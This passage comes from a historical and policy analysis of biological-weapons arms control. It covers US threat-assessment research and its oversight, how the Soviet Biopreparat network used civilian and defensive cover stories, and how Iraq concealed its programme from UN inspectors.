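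Whether the anthrax plan was lawful depends on what counts as a known threat. In the plan's favor, the strain already existed, the amount was tiny, and soldiers were relying on the vaccine. But an attacker would also want to make vaccine-resistant anthrax, and the CIA had found no sign that anyone intended to use the strain. Susan Wright's test, which requires evidence that someone poses a threat with the microbe in question, only partly settles the question. The plan still had a reasonable protective case, mainly because the Pentagon had first tried to get a sample from the strain's makers.

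### How other states reacted

RFE/RL (2001) reported that the White House acknowledged the research on the day of the disclosure and called it purely defensive. Foreign governments said little. In the Geneva negotiations, Germany and Australia defended the American programme, while Iran and China criticised it in what Leitenberg calls the most oblique and mild terms. The Acronym Institute's press list (2001) includes an Associated Press headline about Russian worry over the anthrax plan. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure, and attention to the subject largely faded.

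European governments were uneasy about the projects, though they stayed silent. One European official told Brugger that the projects would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. The official added that Washington would have been the first to object if it had found another country doing the same. American officials told Miller and colleagues that there would have been vociferous protests if a suspect country had run the same combination of projects. Leonard told Brugger that arguable violations seldom become big issues unless some party has other reasons to raise them. If so, the quiet response in 2001 is weak evidence that governments accepted the American interpretation.

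The State Department later judged other countries by a stricter standard. In a 2005 report, it accused China of keeping parts of an offensive programme and noted that Chinese military scientists had published studies of how microbes behave in aerosols. Enemark points out that the United States was by then planning research in the same area.

The secrecy also harmed the treaty. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the inspection protocol that summer. When reporters asked Clarke about this, she answered "absolutely not", but she then listed the exposure of biodefence information among the protocol's faults. They also asked whether the newspaper's disclosures had endangered the country, and she said she did not think enough detail had come out to harm the programme. If she was right, the government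 could have described the projects in similar detail in its yearly reports. Leonard's main criticism was that it had not been open about them.

### The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center

In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores posted to American offices killed five people. Federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million that year, and the Bush administration requested $7.6 billion for 2005. The new Department of Homeland Security gave threat assessment a permanent place in the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which it set up at Fort Detrick. One half of the Center analyses evidence from biological crimes, and the other, the Biological Threat Characterization Center, studies present and future threats in the laboratory.

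The Center's early plans alarmed arms-control specialists. In February 2004 its deputy director, George Korch, summarised its tasks in a list of verbs that ran from "acquire" and "grow" to "package" and "disperse". Enemark observes that the same words would describe an offensive programme. Okutani (2007) writes in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* that the original intention was to classify all the work.

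Later that year, Gerald Parker, a Homeland Security official, said that the Center would not make pathogens more harmful for "what-if" studies, but that it might have to examine such a pathogen if it had validated information that somebody else had made one. This limit comes close to Wright's test, but the information could be secret, and then only the government would know whether it had kept its promise.

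### Tucker against Petro and Carus

Tucker thought the new emphasis on laboratory threat assessment would make the United States less safe. He argued that terrorists' known efforts were crude and that no state had ever given them a finished biological weapon, so the research assumed skills they would not have for years. Scientists who tried to guess an enemy's next invention would probably guess wrong. He also expected other governments, unsure of American intentions, to react to American capabilities by starting similar programmes, which might be defensive at first and later become offensive.

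Tucker considered leakage the most serious risk. By June 2004 more than 11,000 people in the United States had permission to work with the most dangerous agents. Background checks cannot identify every spy or disturbed employee among so many people, and a vial is easy to hide. Tucker noted that the quality of the anthrax in the 2001 letters suggested somebody with experience inside American biodefence. If so, the defensive effort had already contributed to the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

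Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, argued for the Center's work. They argued that intelligence assessments of biological threats are often late or unclear, while advances in biology and the interest of non-state groups keep adding to the list of possible threats. Officials dividing a budget among vaccines, drugs and detectors need a way to check which of these threats are real, ideally with experimental data on the actual hazards. Laboratory tests can also show that a feared agent is harmless in practice, so that nobody has to spend eight years developing a vaccine against it.

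The historical record Okutani assembled partly supports each side. During the Second World War American scientists had almost no intelligence on enemy programmes, so they assumed their enemies had done whatever was technically possible. They were wrong about Germany, which had no such weapons programme, and about Japan, which was dropping plague-infested fleas while the Americans worried about anthrax bombs. This shows how badly planning without intelligence can go wrong, as Petro and Carus would expect. But experiments in American laboratories could not have revealed what the Japanese were doing, which is closer to Tucker's point. The American and Canadian programmes produced one successful vaccine during the war, against the cattle disease rinderpest. That project began as a purely defensive one, and scientists considered the virus as a weapon only after they had solved the main problems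 of defence.

The two positions partly overlap. Tucker accepted that it might occasionally be necessary to test a vaccine against an engineered pathogen that another country had already made, provided the president authorised it after a review by several agencies. The Russian anthrax strain could have qualified. Petro and Carus wanted strict administrative rules to keep the research within the law. They and Tucker disagree mainly about agents that nobody is known to possess, and there Tucker has the stronger case. An experiment can show that an invented microbe would be dangerous, but not whether anyone else will ever make it, which is what an official choosing between vaccines most needs to know. Petro and Carus's argument holds for agents that do exist, where the gaps in knowledge are real.

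### Who checks the work

The Department of Homeland Security set up a fuller review than the 1990s projects had gone through. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) describes the process. A compliance office, separate from the research offices, examines every project for consistency with the convention before work begins. Difficult cases go to a Compliance Review Group of senior officials, and if the group cannot agree, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides.

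All of these people work for the department that wants the research, and some oversee the research areas concerned. Tucker had already criticised the Pentagon for the same arrangement, since lawyers whose agency has a stake in a project may come under pressure to find loopholes. He proposed a board drawn from several departments, including State, and detailed reports on secret projects to the intelligence committees of Congress. The Clear Vision case suggests that such a board would help but not guarantee a strict result, because a review by several departments approved the bomblet.

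In 2007 the outside checks on the Center were weak. A committee of the National Academies advised on the science but did not review compliance with the treaty. The federal advisory board on biological research open to misuse had no mandate to examine classified programmes. The Center's new building, estimated to cost $141 million, was designed so that officials could close all of it to anyone without a security clearance. The department expected more than 95 per cent of the eventual staff to need a top-level clearance. The department said it would publish as much of the research as possible. Its first assessment of bioterrorism risks was classified. Battelle completed that assessment in nine months, and the department sent it to the White House in January 2006.

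The United States has made one move towards openness by publishing its yearly report under the convention online, starting with the report for 2004. As of October 2026, the convention still has no inspectors, so other governments depend on what the United States chooses to include in that report.

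## How the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme behind Biopreparat

In 1987 the Soviet Union began sending other governments yearly biodefence reports, which falsely described its work as purely defensive. It had been breaching the Biological Weapons Convention since the treaty took effect in 1975. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, estimates that at its peak in the late 1980s the Soviet weapons programme was probably more than ten times the size of the American one that Nixon closed. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which the government presented as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

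### Why Moscow expanded the programme while joining the treaty

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that commanders considered ending it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked for Biopreparat. Instead, the leadership approved an enormous expansion at the end of 1971, four months before it signed the convention.

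Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted money for modern biology. Soviet genetics lagged far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov is credited, perhaps wrongly, with saying that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the military programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

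The General Staff supported the programme because it believed that the United States was ahead in the nuclear arms race and that a secret weapon no enemy had prepared for might make up some of the difference. Joining the convention carried little risk because it had no inspectors. Joining also fitted the policy of Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, who reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would take Western credits and technology for a while and continue its "massive military programs".

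Many Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had ended their weapons programme. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had encouraged such doubts after Nixon's announcement, when the FBI and the Army used a double agent to send Moscow false messages claiming that a secret American programme continued. The White House learned of the messages in early 1971, and they stopped by the middle of that year.

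Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, concludes from interviews with former officials and scientists that it did not affect the Soviet decision. The book he wrote with Zilinskas is more cautious. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of it, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the messages may have strengthened a belief that Soviet leaders already held. Leitenberg also points out that the Politburo papers available to him never mention the messages, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what anyone thought in 1971.

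The papers recording the decision remain secret, so its purpose is uncertain. Leitenberg infers that the likely targets were in Europe and China, because Soviet aircraft lacked the range to deliver the weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed also named China, but none of them had the clearance to see war plans.

### A civilian organisation under military orders

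A secret decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, and a second decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The director of Ovchinnikov's old institute has dated the first of the governing decrees to 1973, so the sequence is unclear. Biopreparat formally belonged to the state agency for the microbiological industry but took orders from the 15th Directorate, a small office of the Ministry of Defence that managed the whole biological programme.

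Work on weapons against people was code-named Ferment, and work on weapons against livestock and crops was code-named Ekology. Four organisations did most of this work. The sites in the table below come from Zilinskas and from lecture slides by CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. The staff figures come from *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology that relied on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat.

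| Organisation | Main role | Sites | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | Direction, weapons development, production and testing | 5 | About 15,000 |
| Biopreparat | Research and production under civilian cover | 5 main sites and about 40 others | About 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against animals and plants | 5 institutes, plus standby plants | About 10,000 |
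| Ministry of Health | Mainly defence, through the anti-plague system | 6 anti-plague institutes and about 80 stations | No separate figure |

Historians are more confident about the number of sites than the number of staff. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites, while Issues in Science and Technology gives 47 outside the military and five within it. The counts probably differ because only some include minor plants and institutes that did occasional work. Alibek's total of about 70,000 employees is harder to check. He knew Biopreparat from the inside, but Soviet secrecy rules kept employees of one ministry from learning much about another. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also reject his account of Soviet preparations to put germs on long-range missiles. Even if his total is right, it includes technicians, guards and people who made ordinary medicines, so it is not a count of people who knowingly worked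 on weapons.

At least seven or eight of the sites were standby plants. According to Leitenberg, they could together have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war. Article I left a gap for such plants because it does not forbid spare production capacity.

### Three explanations for the same building

According to CISSM, each Biopreparat institute had two cover stories, which Soviet officials called "legends". The "open legend", meant for neighbours and other outsiders, was that the institute did civilian work. Anyone who discovered that it also did secret work was told the "closed legend", that this work was defence against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance were officially told about the weapons. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance.

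The civilian cover story was partly true, since about 15 per cent of the institutes' work was civilian. The country also had a large industry that grew microbes to make medicines, food supplements and animal feed, so a fermenter or a delivery of laboratory supplies looked normal. Vector publicly claimed to develop biological pesticides for farms, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened after an explosion at a Russian disease research lab* (2019). Ovchinnikov's original aim also made the cover story more believable, because the weapons money paid for laboratories that could do respectable biology.

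Open scientific work also helped to hide secret work. Many medical institutes whose scientists could publish abroad and receive foreign visitors also had one to three closed laboratories that required clearance to enter. Zilinskas found that these laboratories worked on the defensive programme. Most of the staff could have answered a visitor's questions honestly without revealing anything about that work.

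The civilian cover story did not easily explain why a pesticide institute would have officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, on its staff. The defensive story did, because research on protection against enemy germs could plausibly be secret. Zilinskas gives the example of a local official who became curious about the nearby Biopreparat institute. The official would be told that the research was defensive and therefore secret, which discouraged further questions.

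Few employees knew officially about the weapons, but others could guess. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the Biological Weapons Convention. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had reported that the treaty was in force but had not printed Article I. Colleagues in military institutes did know about the treaty, but the KGB told them that the Americans were cheating. Domaradskij scorned claims of ignorance and thought that only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for. Both accounts may be true, since a technician who grew cultures for a numbered project might have suspected very little, while a laboratory head could hardly have failed to know.

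### Which words of Article I the cover used

Only one of the two cover stories for Biopreparat relied on the convention's exemption for defence, though accounts often say that the Soviet Union hid its weapons behind that exemption. This was the claim of secret work on defences against enemy germs, which came under "protective" purposes in Article I. The story about pesticides, medicines and animal feed came under "other peaceful purposes", and a country with no biodefence could have used the same excuse. A claim to be developing a vaccine would strictly have come under "prophylactic".

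This matching is an inference from how the cover stories worked, since the Soviet decrees are still secret and the stories served to mislead local officials as much as foreign lawyers. In public, Soviet diplomats at first relied on denial, telling the United Nations disarmament conference in June 1975 that their country had never had an offensive programme and so had no stocks to destroy. The word "protective" became more important after 1986, when the parties agreed to report on their biodefence and Moscow had to describe some of its laboratories.

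If the treaty had banned protective work, the Soviet Union would have lost its best explanation for secret laboratories that handled dangerous microbes. But it would still have had the factories, most of the equipment and a civilian reason for both.

### The defensive programme and its uses

The Soviet Union also had a large and genuine defensive programme. Its main civilian part was the anti-plague system, a Ministry of Health network of institutes and field stations that watched for plague and other dangerous diseases. In the 1950s and 1960s the ministry set up five commissions to direct this research. The fifth was responsible for protecting the population from unusual diseases and biological attack, and its work became known as Problem 5.

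The Ministry of Defence chose the Problem 5 tasks and passed them through the health ministry to a commission at the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, which assigned them to laboratories. Generals ran the commission, but most of the scientists who did the work had never heard of Problem 5. They developed vaccines and detection methods, and one project tested the antibiotics commonly used in Western countries. Before the 1980 Moscow Olympics, officials feared that visitors might bring in exotic viruses, so laboratories prepared ways to diagnose and treat infections.

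Some of this work had clear benefits, so the programme was more than a front. From the 1960s, anti-plague institutes trained mobile teams of about 20 people who could set up a laboratory within hours, identify a disease and organise the response. Domaradskij, who ran the institute in Rostov, said he created the first team. The teams helped to contain cholera outbreaks in Georgia in the 1970s and went to Armenia after the 1988 earthquake. Earlier, military scientists had developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock. Recorded anthrax deaths among Soviet farm animals fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960, as vaccination spread.

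The anti-plague system nevertheless helped the offensive programme. Problem 5 supplied the closed legend. Anti-plague scientists collected microbes in the field and had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the military. They also trained military scientists, and their methods for handling dangerous microbes saved the weapons laboratories much difficult work. Most of them probably did not know where their samples and reports went.

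The anti-plague institute in Volgograd worked closely with two Biopreparat institutes from 1983 to 1990 on two bacteria that cause disease in animals and people. Zilinskas believes this collaboration probably included work on turning the bacteria into weapons. The Volgograd institute had begun as a Problem 5 site and had no local outbreaks to study, unlike the other anti-plague institutes. Its collection of these bacteria was useful to both programmes, so a list of its contents would not have shown which one the institute was serving.

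The defensive programme also benefited, as Problem 5 laboratories had ample funds while Soviet civilian biology was generally short of money. Two Biopreparat institutes collaborated on defensive tasks, and the military tested protective equipment as well as weapons at its site on an island in the Aral Sea. But military sponsorship also brought secrecy that restricted use of the research. The Gamaleya Institute gathered the research into more than 30 volumes and stamped them all top secret, including reports that had already been made public. In the mid-1990s a former director of the institute tried to declassify the parts on decontamination and other subjects useful to civilians, but a general stopped him.

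In its 1987 report to other governments, the Soviet Union named ten health institutions as part of its biodefence, among them four anti-plague institutes and an anti-plague station in Georgia. Most of these did defensive work, so a reader could have checked much of the list and found it accurate. The Soviet Union deceived other governments by claiming that it had no other programme.

### A disputed experiment at Vector

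Scientists at Vector added genetic material from other viruses to vaccinia, the mild virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Alibek said this was weapons work that used vaccinia as a safe stand-in for smallpox. The institute said it was vaccine research, which was reasonable on its face. American laboratories used similar methods to make experimental vaccines, because an altered vaccinia virus can train the immune system to recognise a second disease.

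The experiment alone cannot settle the argument, so the evidence has to come from the wider programme. CISSM lists the vaccinia hybrids under Chimera, a project within Ferment, the programme to develop weapons for use against people. This supports Alibek, but historians know about such projects largely from former staff, and the documents that would confirm who ordered the work remain closed.

The institute's answer proves little either way. Zilinskas reports that the prepared explanation for work on a dangerous virus under Ferment was vaccine development, so scientists hiding a weapons project would have given the same answer as honest vaccine researchers. Many of Vector's staff may also have believed this explanation. If only 30 people there had clearance for weapons work, a laboratory scientist could sincerely have thought he was making a vaccine while his director reported the results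 to the military.

The original order, with the name of the office that received the results, would help to decide the case. So would records of what the scientists did next, since a vaccine project should lead to challenge tests, safety studies and eventually trials in people, while a weapons project would move towards the more dangerous virus. Without these records, Alibek's explanation seems likelier because Vector's secret mission was to develop weapons. That judgement still depends on the intent of the national programme, but defectors and former staff have since described that programme.

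### Sverdlovsk

The first serious threat to the cover came in April 1979, when an accident at a military production plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores. The wind carried them over part of the city and on to six villages, and more than 60 people died. The Soviet government said the outbreak was natural and blamed meat from infected animals.

The explanation was plausible because anthrax is common in livestock. The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter with Moscow six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente, the easing of tensions between the two countries. In 1988, at the invitation of the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, three Soviet medical experts travelled to the United States to argue that the outbreak had a natural origin. Meselson led a team to the city after the Soviet Union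 collapsed, and in 1994 the team reported that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military compound.

A visit in 1979 might have settled the question quickly, since even a generous reading of "protective" would hardly cover a plant built for mass production. But the convention gave no one the right to visit, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Perversely, the accident led Moscow to close this openly military plant and move its weapons production to a supposedly civilian Biopreparat factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

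### The defectors

In November 1986 the Politburo was already discussing what to do with the biological programme, partly because Soviet officials expected the Chemical Weapons Convention, then under negotiation, to bring foreign inspectors to their sites. According to CISSM, officials planned to destroy the weapons stocks and the lines for filling munitions within about 18 months, but the military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions. The plan left advanced research untouched, so it would have removed what only a weapons programme needs and kept much of what Moscow could describe as defence.

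Western governments knew little of this until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in 1989. Leitenberg dates this to October, which fits better with what followed than the March date in Zilinskas's 2016 study. British and American officials questioned Pasechnik for months and then asked Moscow to end the programme. CISSM dates their formal protest to 15 May 1990. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March, but he dates the pressure campaign that followed from May.

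Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw the arms industry drafted the Soviet reply, and Alibek took it to the foreign ministry. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told Alibek that he knew who he was and what he did, and that "none of what is written here is true". CISSM recounts the scene from Alibek's side, so the exact words are uncertain. But the account fits other evidence that the foreign ministry had to defend a programme that the military would not fully explain to it.

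American and British leaders and officials pressed their Soviet counterparts about the weapons programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. They kept the dispute private to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, who was negotiating large cuts in other weapons. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg concludes from Politburo papers that he certainly knew about it, although military officials also lied to him about parts of it.

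American and British specialists first visited Biopreparat institutes in 1991, and their hosts continued to give false explanations for what the visitors saw. The Soviet side demanded visits in return, and the Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that Alibek and his colleagues toured Fort Detrick on 11 December. This seemingly fair exchange treated the United States, which said it had complied with the treaty, as no less suspect than the Soviet Union, which had breached it, and gave Moscow a subject to argue about for years.

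Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992. His account mattered because he had overseen work at many sites, while Pasechnik had run one institute. But the government in Moscow had made its most important admission by then.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral visits

Boris Yeltsin took charge in the Kremlin as the Soviet Union broke up, and the United States pressed him to tell the truth about the weapons programme. In early 1992 he acknowledged that the country had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention, and in April he ordered its end. He also promised to dismiss the officials responsible, some of whom had advised him to continue the programme, but they kept their posts.

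The parties had agreed to exchange reports on their past work, but Russia's first report was so poor that it renewed Western suspicions. Another defector said that the programme was still running. Russian, American and British officials met in Moscow in September and signed a joint statement. According to Leitenberg and CISSM, Russia admitted that the offensive work had continued until March 1992 and promised access to the Ministry of Defence's biological sites.

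CISSM reports that visits between 1992 and 1994 confirmed what the British and Americans already believed. But the Russians never gave proper access to the military institutes. Their negotiators first insisted that the three countries agree on definitions and detailed rules for visits, saying that the lack of rules had led to false accusations. They then asked to see American military medical laboratories overseas. The foreign ministry sometimes accepted compromises that the military later withdrew. The talks were over by 1996, and Yeltsin had told President Clinton that he did not want to hear about the subject again.

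The pattern of the talks suggests that Russia was obstructing them, because each agreement led to a new condition and none led to regular visits. Still, the Russian requests had some justification. Visitors need rules, and military medical laboratories abroad can look suspicious to an outsider. The United States also claimed a right to secret defensive work, so it could not easily say that secrecy at a Russian site proved a violation. The three governments had left the biggest gap in the statement by promising access without first settling how it would work.

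### The Russian sites today

Much of the old Biopreparat network is now fairly well known. American and European money helped its institutes move to civilian research, and the accompanying visits and joint projects let foreigners see what the institutes were doing. Leitenberg writes that these programmes gave assurance about both the Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry sites. The production plant at Stepnogorsk is gone. A US health department programme supported studies at Vector from 2000 on subjects such as hepatitis C, according to the National Academies' *State Research Center of Virology and Biotechnology Vector*. But the openness had limits, and after an explosion at Vector in 2019, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists criticised Russia for letting the World Health Organization learn of it from the press.

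Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main Ministry of Defence institutes, in Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), were still closed to foreign visitors. Zilinskas assumes that the institutes kept their old strains and that government archives hold the instructions for using them, but he cannot say whether the institutes' research is offensive, defensive or both. Russia's anti-plague institutes have also stayed closed, while most of those in other former Soviet republics have admitted outsiders.

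Russia has since withdrawn Yeltsin's admission. Its official position since Vladimir Putin came to power is in effect the closed legend, that the Soviet Union had only a defensive programme and never broke the convention. In a 2012 newspaper article, Putin listed "genetic" systems among the weapons of the future, and his defence minister promised to develop weapons of the kinds he had named. Leitenberg and Zilinskas both argue that a genetic weapon would violate the convention. Putin's remark is not evidence of a laboratory programme, and neither man claims that it is.

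For years the US State Department questioned in its annual compliance reports whether Russia was obeying the treaty. In April 2021 it assessed that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of Articles I and II, and it repeated the finding in later reports. Russia rejects the finding. The public reports give little of the evidence behind it, and while the three military institutes remain closed, outsiders cannot confirm it or check Russia's claim that the work there is protective.

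## How Iraq used civilian plants and a claim of defensive research

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, five months after it finished filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. These dates come from *The Biological Weapons Programme*, a history by UNMOVIC, the last UN inspectorate in Iraq. Article I therefore did not bind Iraq while it built its arsenal, although under international law a signatory should generally not defeat a treaty's purpose. Iraq had ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1931, but that treaty bans only the use of such weapons.

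After an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April. The resolution invited Iraq to ratify the convention, gave it fifteen days to declare its weapons, and required it to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of all its biological weapons and agents and "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities". It also created the UN Special Commission, whose inspectors could visit the sites Iraq declared and any others they chose.

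The resolution has no protective exemption. It ordered the removal of "all stocks of agents," whatever their purpose, and unlike Article I, it covered research. A claim of defensive research therefore gave Iraq less legal protection than it would have given an ordinary party to the convention, although Iraq's lawyers could perhaps have argued that a laboratory working only on vaccines had nothing to do with weapons. Iraq used the claim mainly to persuade inspectors that there was little to find.

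### The programme and its sites

Iraq's army first learned about biological weapons through defensive work. In 1964 it formed a Chemical Corps to protect troops, and some officers trained abroad in detection, protective equipment and the effects of agents. UNMOVIC calls such work legitimate but considers the knowledge an important prerequisite for the later weapons. One officer, Nizar Attar, attended courses at Fort McClellan in the United States. He later ran the chemical weapons programme and brought biological work into it, according to *Biological Warfare*, part of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

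Iraq's first attempt to develop biological weapons began in 1974 at an institute that officially belonged to the Ministry of Higher Education but answered to the security services. The government closed it after about four years, citing poor results, and jailed some of the staff for fraud. Work resumed in 1985 at Muthanna, the main chemical weapons complex, which Iraq called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. In 1987 the biological group moved to Salman Pak, south of Baghdad. UNMOVIC estimates that the whole biological programme cost tens of millions of dollars, while the chemical and missile programmes each cost hundreds of millions. About 30 facilities contributed, many of them only by supplying staff, equipment or bacterial samples.

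At Salman Pak, the group joined the forensic department of a technical centre run by the security services. The department's official task was to test food and water, a real concern for leaders who feared poisoning. But the site also had a chamber for exposing animals to aerosols, which UNMOVIC considered inconsistent with food testing.

Iraq built its main production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert west of Baghdad between March and December 1988. Foreign contractors had exposed the true purpose of Muthanna, so Iraq used none at Al Hakam. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq relied more on secrecy than on a civilian cover. It classified the plant's location and placed orders through other organisations. Iraq first had to explain the plant publicly in 1991, when inspectors were about to arrive, and presented it as a plant for biological insecticide and single-cell protein, an animal feed made from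 microbes.

The Daura plant in Baghdad had a much better cover story because most of it was true. A foreign company had built the plant to make a vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which is endemic in Iraqi livestock. After the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programme, ordered more production. His organisation took over Daura in September, stopped making the vaccine, and made botulinum toxin there until January 1991. The conversion required only small changes to the building, including some brick walls. At Al Fudaliyah, an agricultural research centre that the programme took over at about the same time, staff produced another toxin without significantly altering the site.

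The programme also disguised its purchases. A division of the Ministry of Trade ordered equipment and supplies, but its staff worked for the centre at Salman Pak. According to an official direction of January 1986, the division "will be the civilian cover". Baghdad University ordered bacterial strains from abroad for Rihab Taha, the microbiologist who led the research. In 1988 Iraq set up a fake production building to support an order for large fermenters from a Swiss company, but the company could not obtain an export licence. Iraq then took equipment from one of its own veterinary vaccine plants.

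Coalition intelligence had trouble telling civilian plants from military ones. During the war, aircraft destroyed a baby milk factory that the coalition wrongly believed to be an important weapons plant, but did not attack Al Hakam, Daura or Al Fudaliyah.

### How the story changed

Between 1991 and 1995, Iraq gave four different accounts of its biological work. The dates in the table come from UNMOVIC and from the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains the Special Commission's report.

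| Date | Iraq's account | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | It had no biological weapons or related items | The deadline for declarations under Resolution 687 |
| August 1991 | It had done military research at Salman Pak | The first biological inspection |
| 1 July 1995 | It had run an offensive programme and produced agents, but had not put them in weapons | Inspectors had challenged it over its imports |
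| 17 August 1995 | It had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads | Hussein Kamel had left for Jordan ten days earlier |

Iraq's leaders planned the second account. Soon after Iraq accepted the resolution, they decided to remove all traces of the programme and "admit work on research and development only", according to a later Iraqi declaration that UNMOVIC quotes. That summer, staff destroyed weapons and agents, scrubbed buildings and removed records. Scientists had to sign a document forbidding them, on pain of death, to tell inspectors about production.

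When the first team arrived in August, Iraq admitted to a "biological military research programme" at Salman Pak. It said it had imported 103 vials of bacteria, and it gave the inspectors the 90 it had not opened. The admission helped Iraq by explaining why it had trained specialists and dangerous strains, which the foreign suppliers could probably have confirmed selling. It also drew attention away from Al Hakam. Iraq lost little by making it, since bombing had already wrecked the programme's buildings at Salman Pak.

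UNMOVIC's account of this admission does not use the word "defensive", but Iraq's denials implied the claim. Until July 1995 Iraq said it had never had an offensive programme, and military research on germs that is not offensive is almost certainly defensive. Iraq therefore used defence as a fallback, much as Soviet officials used their "closed legend" about Biopreparat. It maintained the claim for almost four years. The Special Commission complained in 1995 of Iraq's "constant denials that it had done anything more than limited research".

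The third account did not last long. On 4 August 1995 Iraq submitted what it called a full, final and complete disclosure, which still denied that it had made weapons. The next day the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, repeated a threat to end cooperation at the end of the month unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions. Hussein Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August. Within a week Aziz had withdrawn the deadline, and the government was accusing Kamel of hiding the information without other leaders' knowledge. The claim that they had not known was false for at least Saddam Hussein, who had endorsed Kamel's decision to conceal Al Hakam, according to the Iraq Survey Group.

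Even after these admissions, Iraq described its motives as defensive. In its 1997 declaration, it said the programme had always arisen from fear that enemies in the region had such weapons or were developing them. Iraqi officials told inspectors that the country had needed a deterrent until it could build a nuclear one. This differed from the claim of defensive research, and the convention does not allow agents for deterrence. Saddam had also authorised the weapons' use against Israel, Saudi Arabia and American forces. The Survey Group could not establish what would have triggered an attack, but thought a threat to the leadership was one likely trigger.

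### How the inspectors broke the cover

Inspectors were suspicious of Al Hakam when they first visited in September 1991. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* lists what they noticed. Air-defence units surrounded the site, some structures resembled bunkers, and its different areas were far apart. Iraq had evidently built it in a hurry, and the commercial case for making feed and insecticide there was weak.

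But the inspectors found no proof. Only one outside laboratory analysed their samples, and the results were negative. The inspectors also assumed that nobody would grow dangerous microbes in a plant with such poor safety equipment, because they judged it by the standards of the laboratories they knew. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination. The inspectors made only one limited inspection of Al Hakam in 1992 and one in 1993. They recognised that the plant at Daura could make agents, but they saw no change to its original design and concluded that it was legitimate.

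CBW Events describes a report from a 1994 inspection which concluded that neither Daura nor Al Hakam could produce biological weapons. According to a former Special Commission official, the report infuriated other members of the team and the Commission's analysts. He published his account nearly five years later, but UNMOVIC confirms that Al Hakam's poor safety equipment reassured inspectors.

Inspectors had also seen some of the weapons without recognising them. In October 1991 they supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. They accepted Iraq's explanation that the bombs belonged to its chemical arsenal, which it had already admitted having. The chemical inspectors did not understand the bombs' unusual markings.

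The breakthrough came when inspectors tried to account for Iraq's purchases. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the 2003 war, quotes the Special Commission's description of a review in autumn 1994 in which inspectors tried to draw up "a material balance" of equipment and growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria. To draw up such a balance, inspectors add up what a country imported, subtract what remains in store, and ask what happened to the rest. They could count growth medium because, unlike the microbes, it does not multiply.

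Iraq imported 42 tonnes of growth medium before 1991, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former inspector who managed the Commission's biological monitoring. Inspectors found 22 tonnes unused, which left 20 tonnes to explain. Iraq said hospitals had used the rest to diagnose infections, but the inspectors replied that both the type and the amount were unsuitable for Iraqi hospitals. They thought the quantity suggested industrial-scale production.

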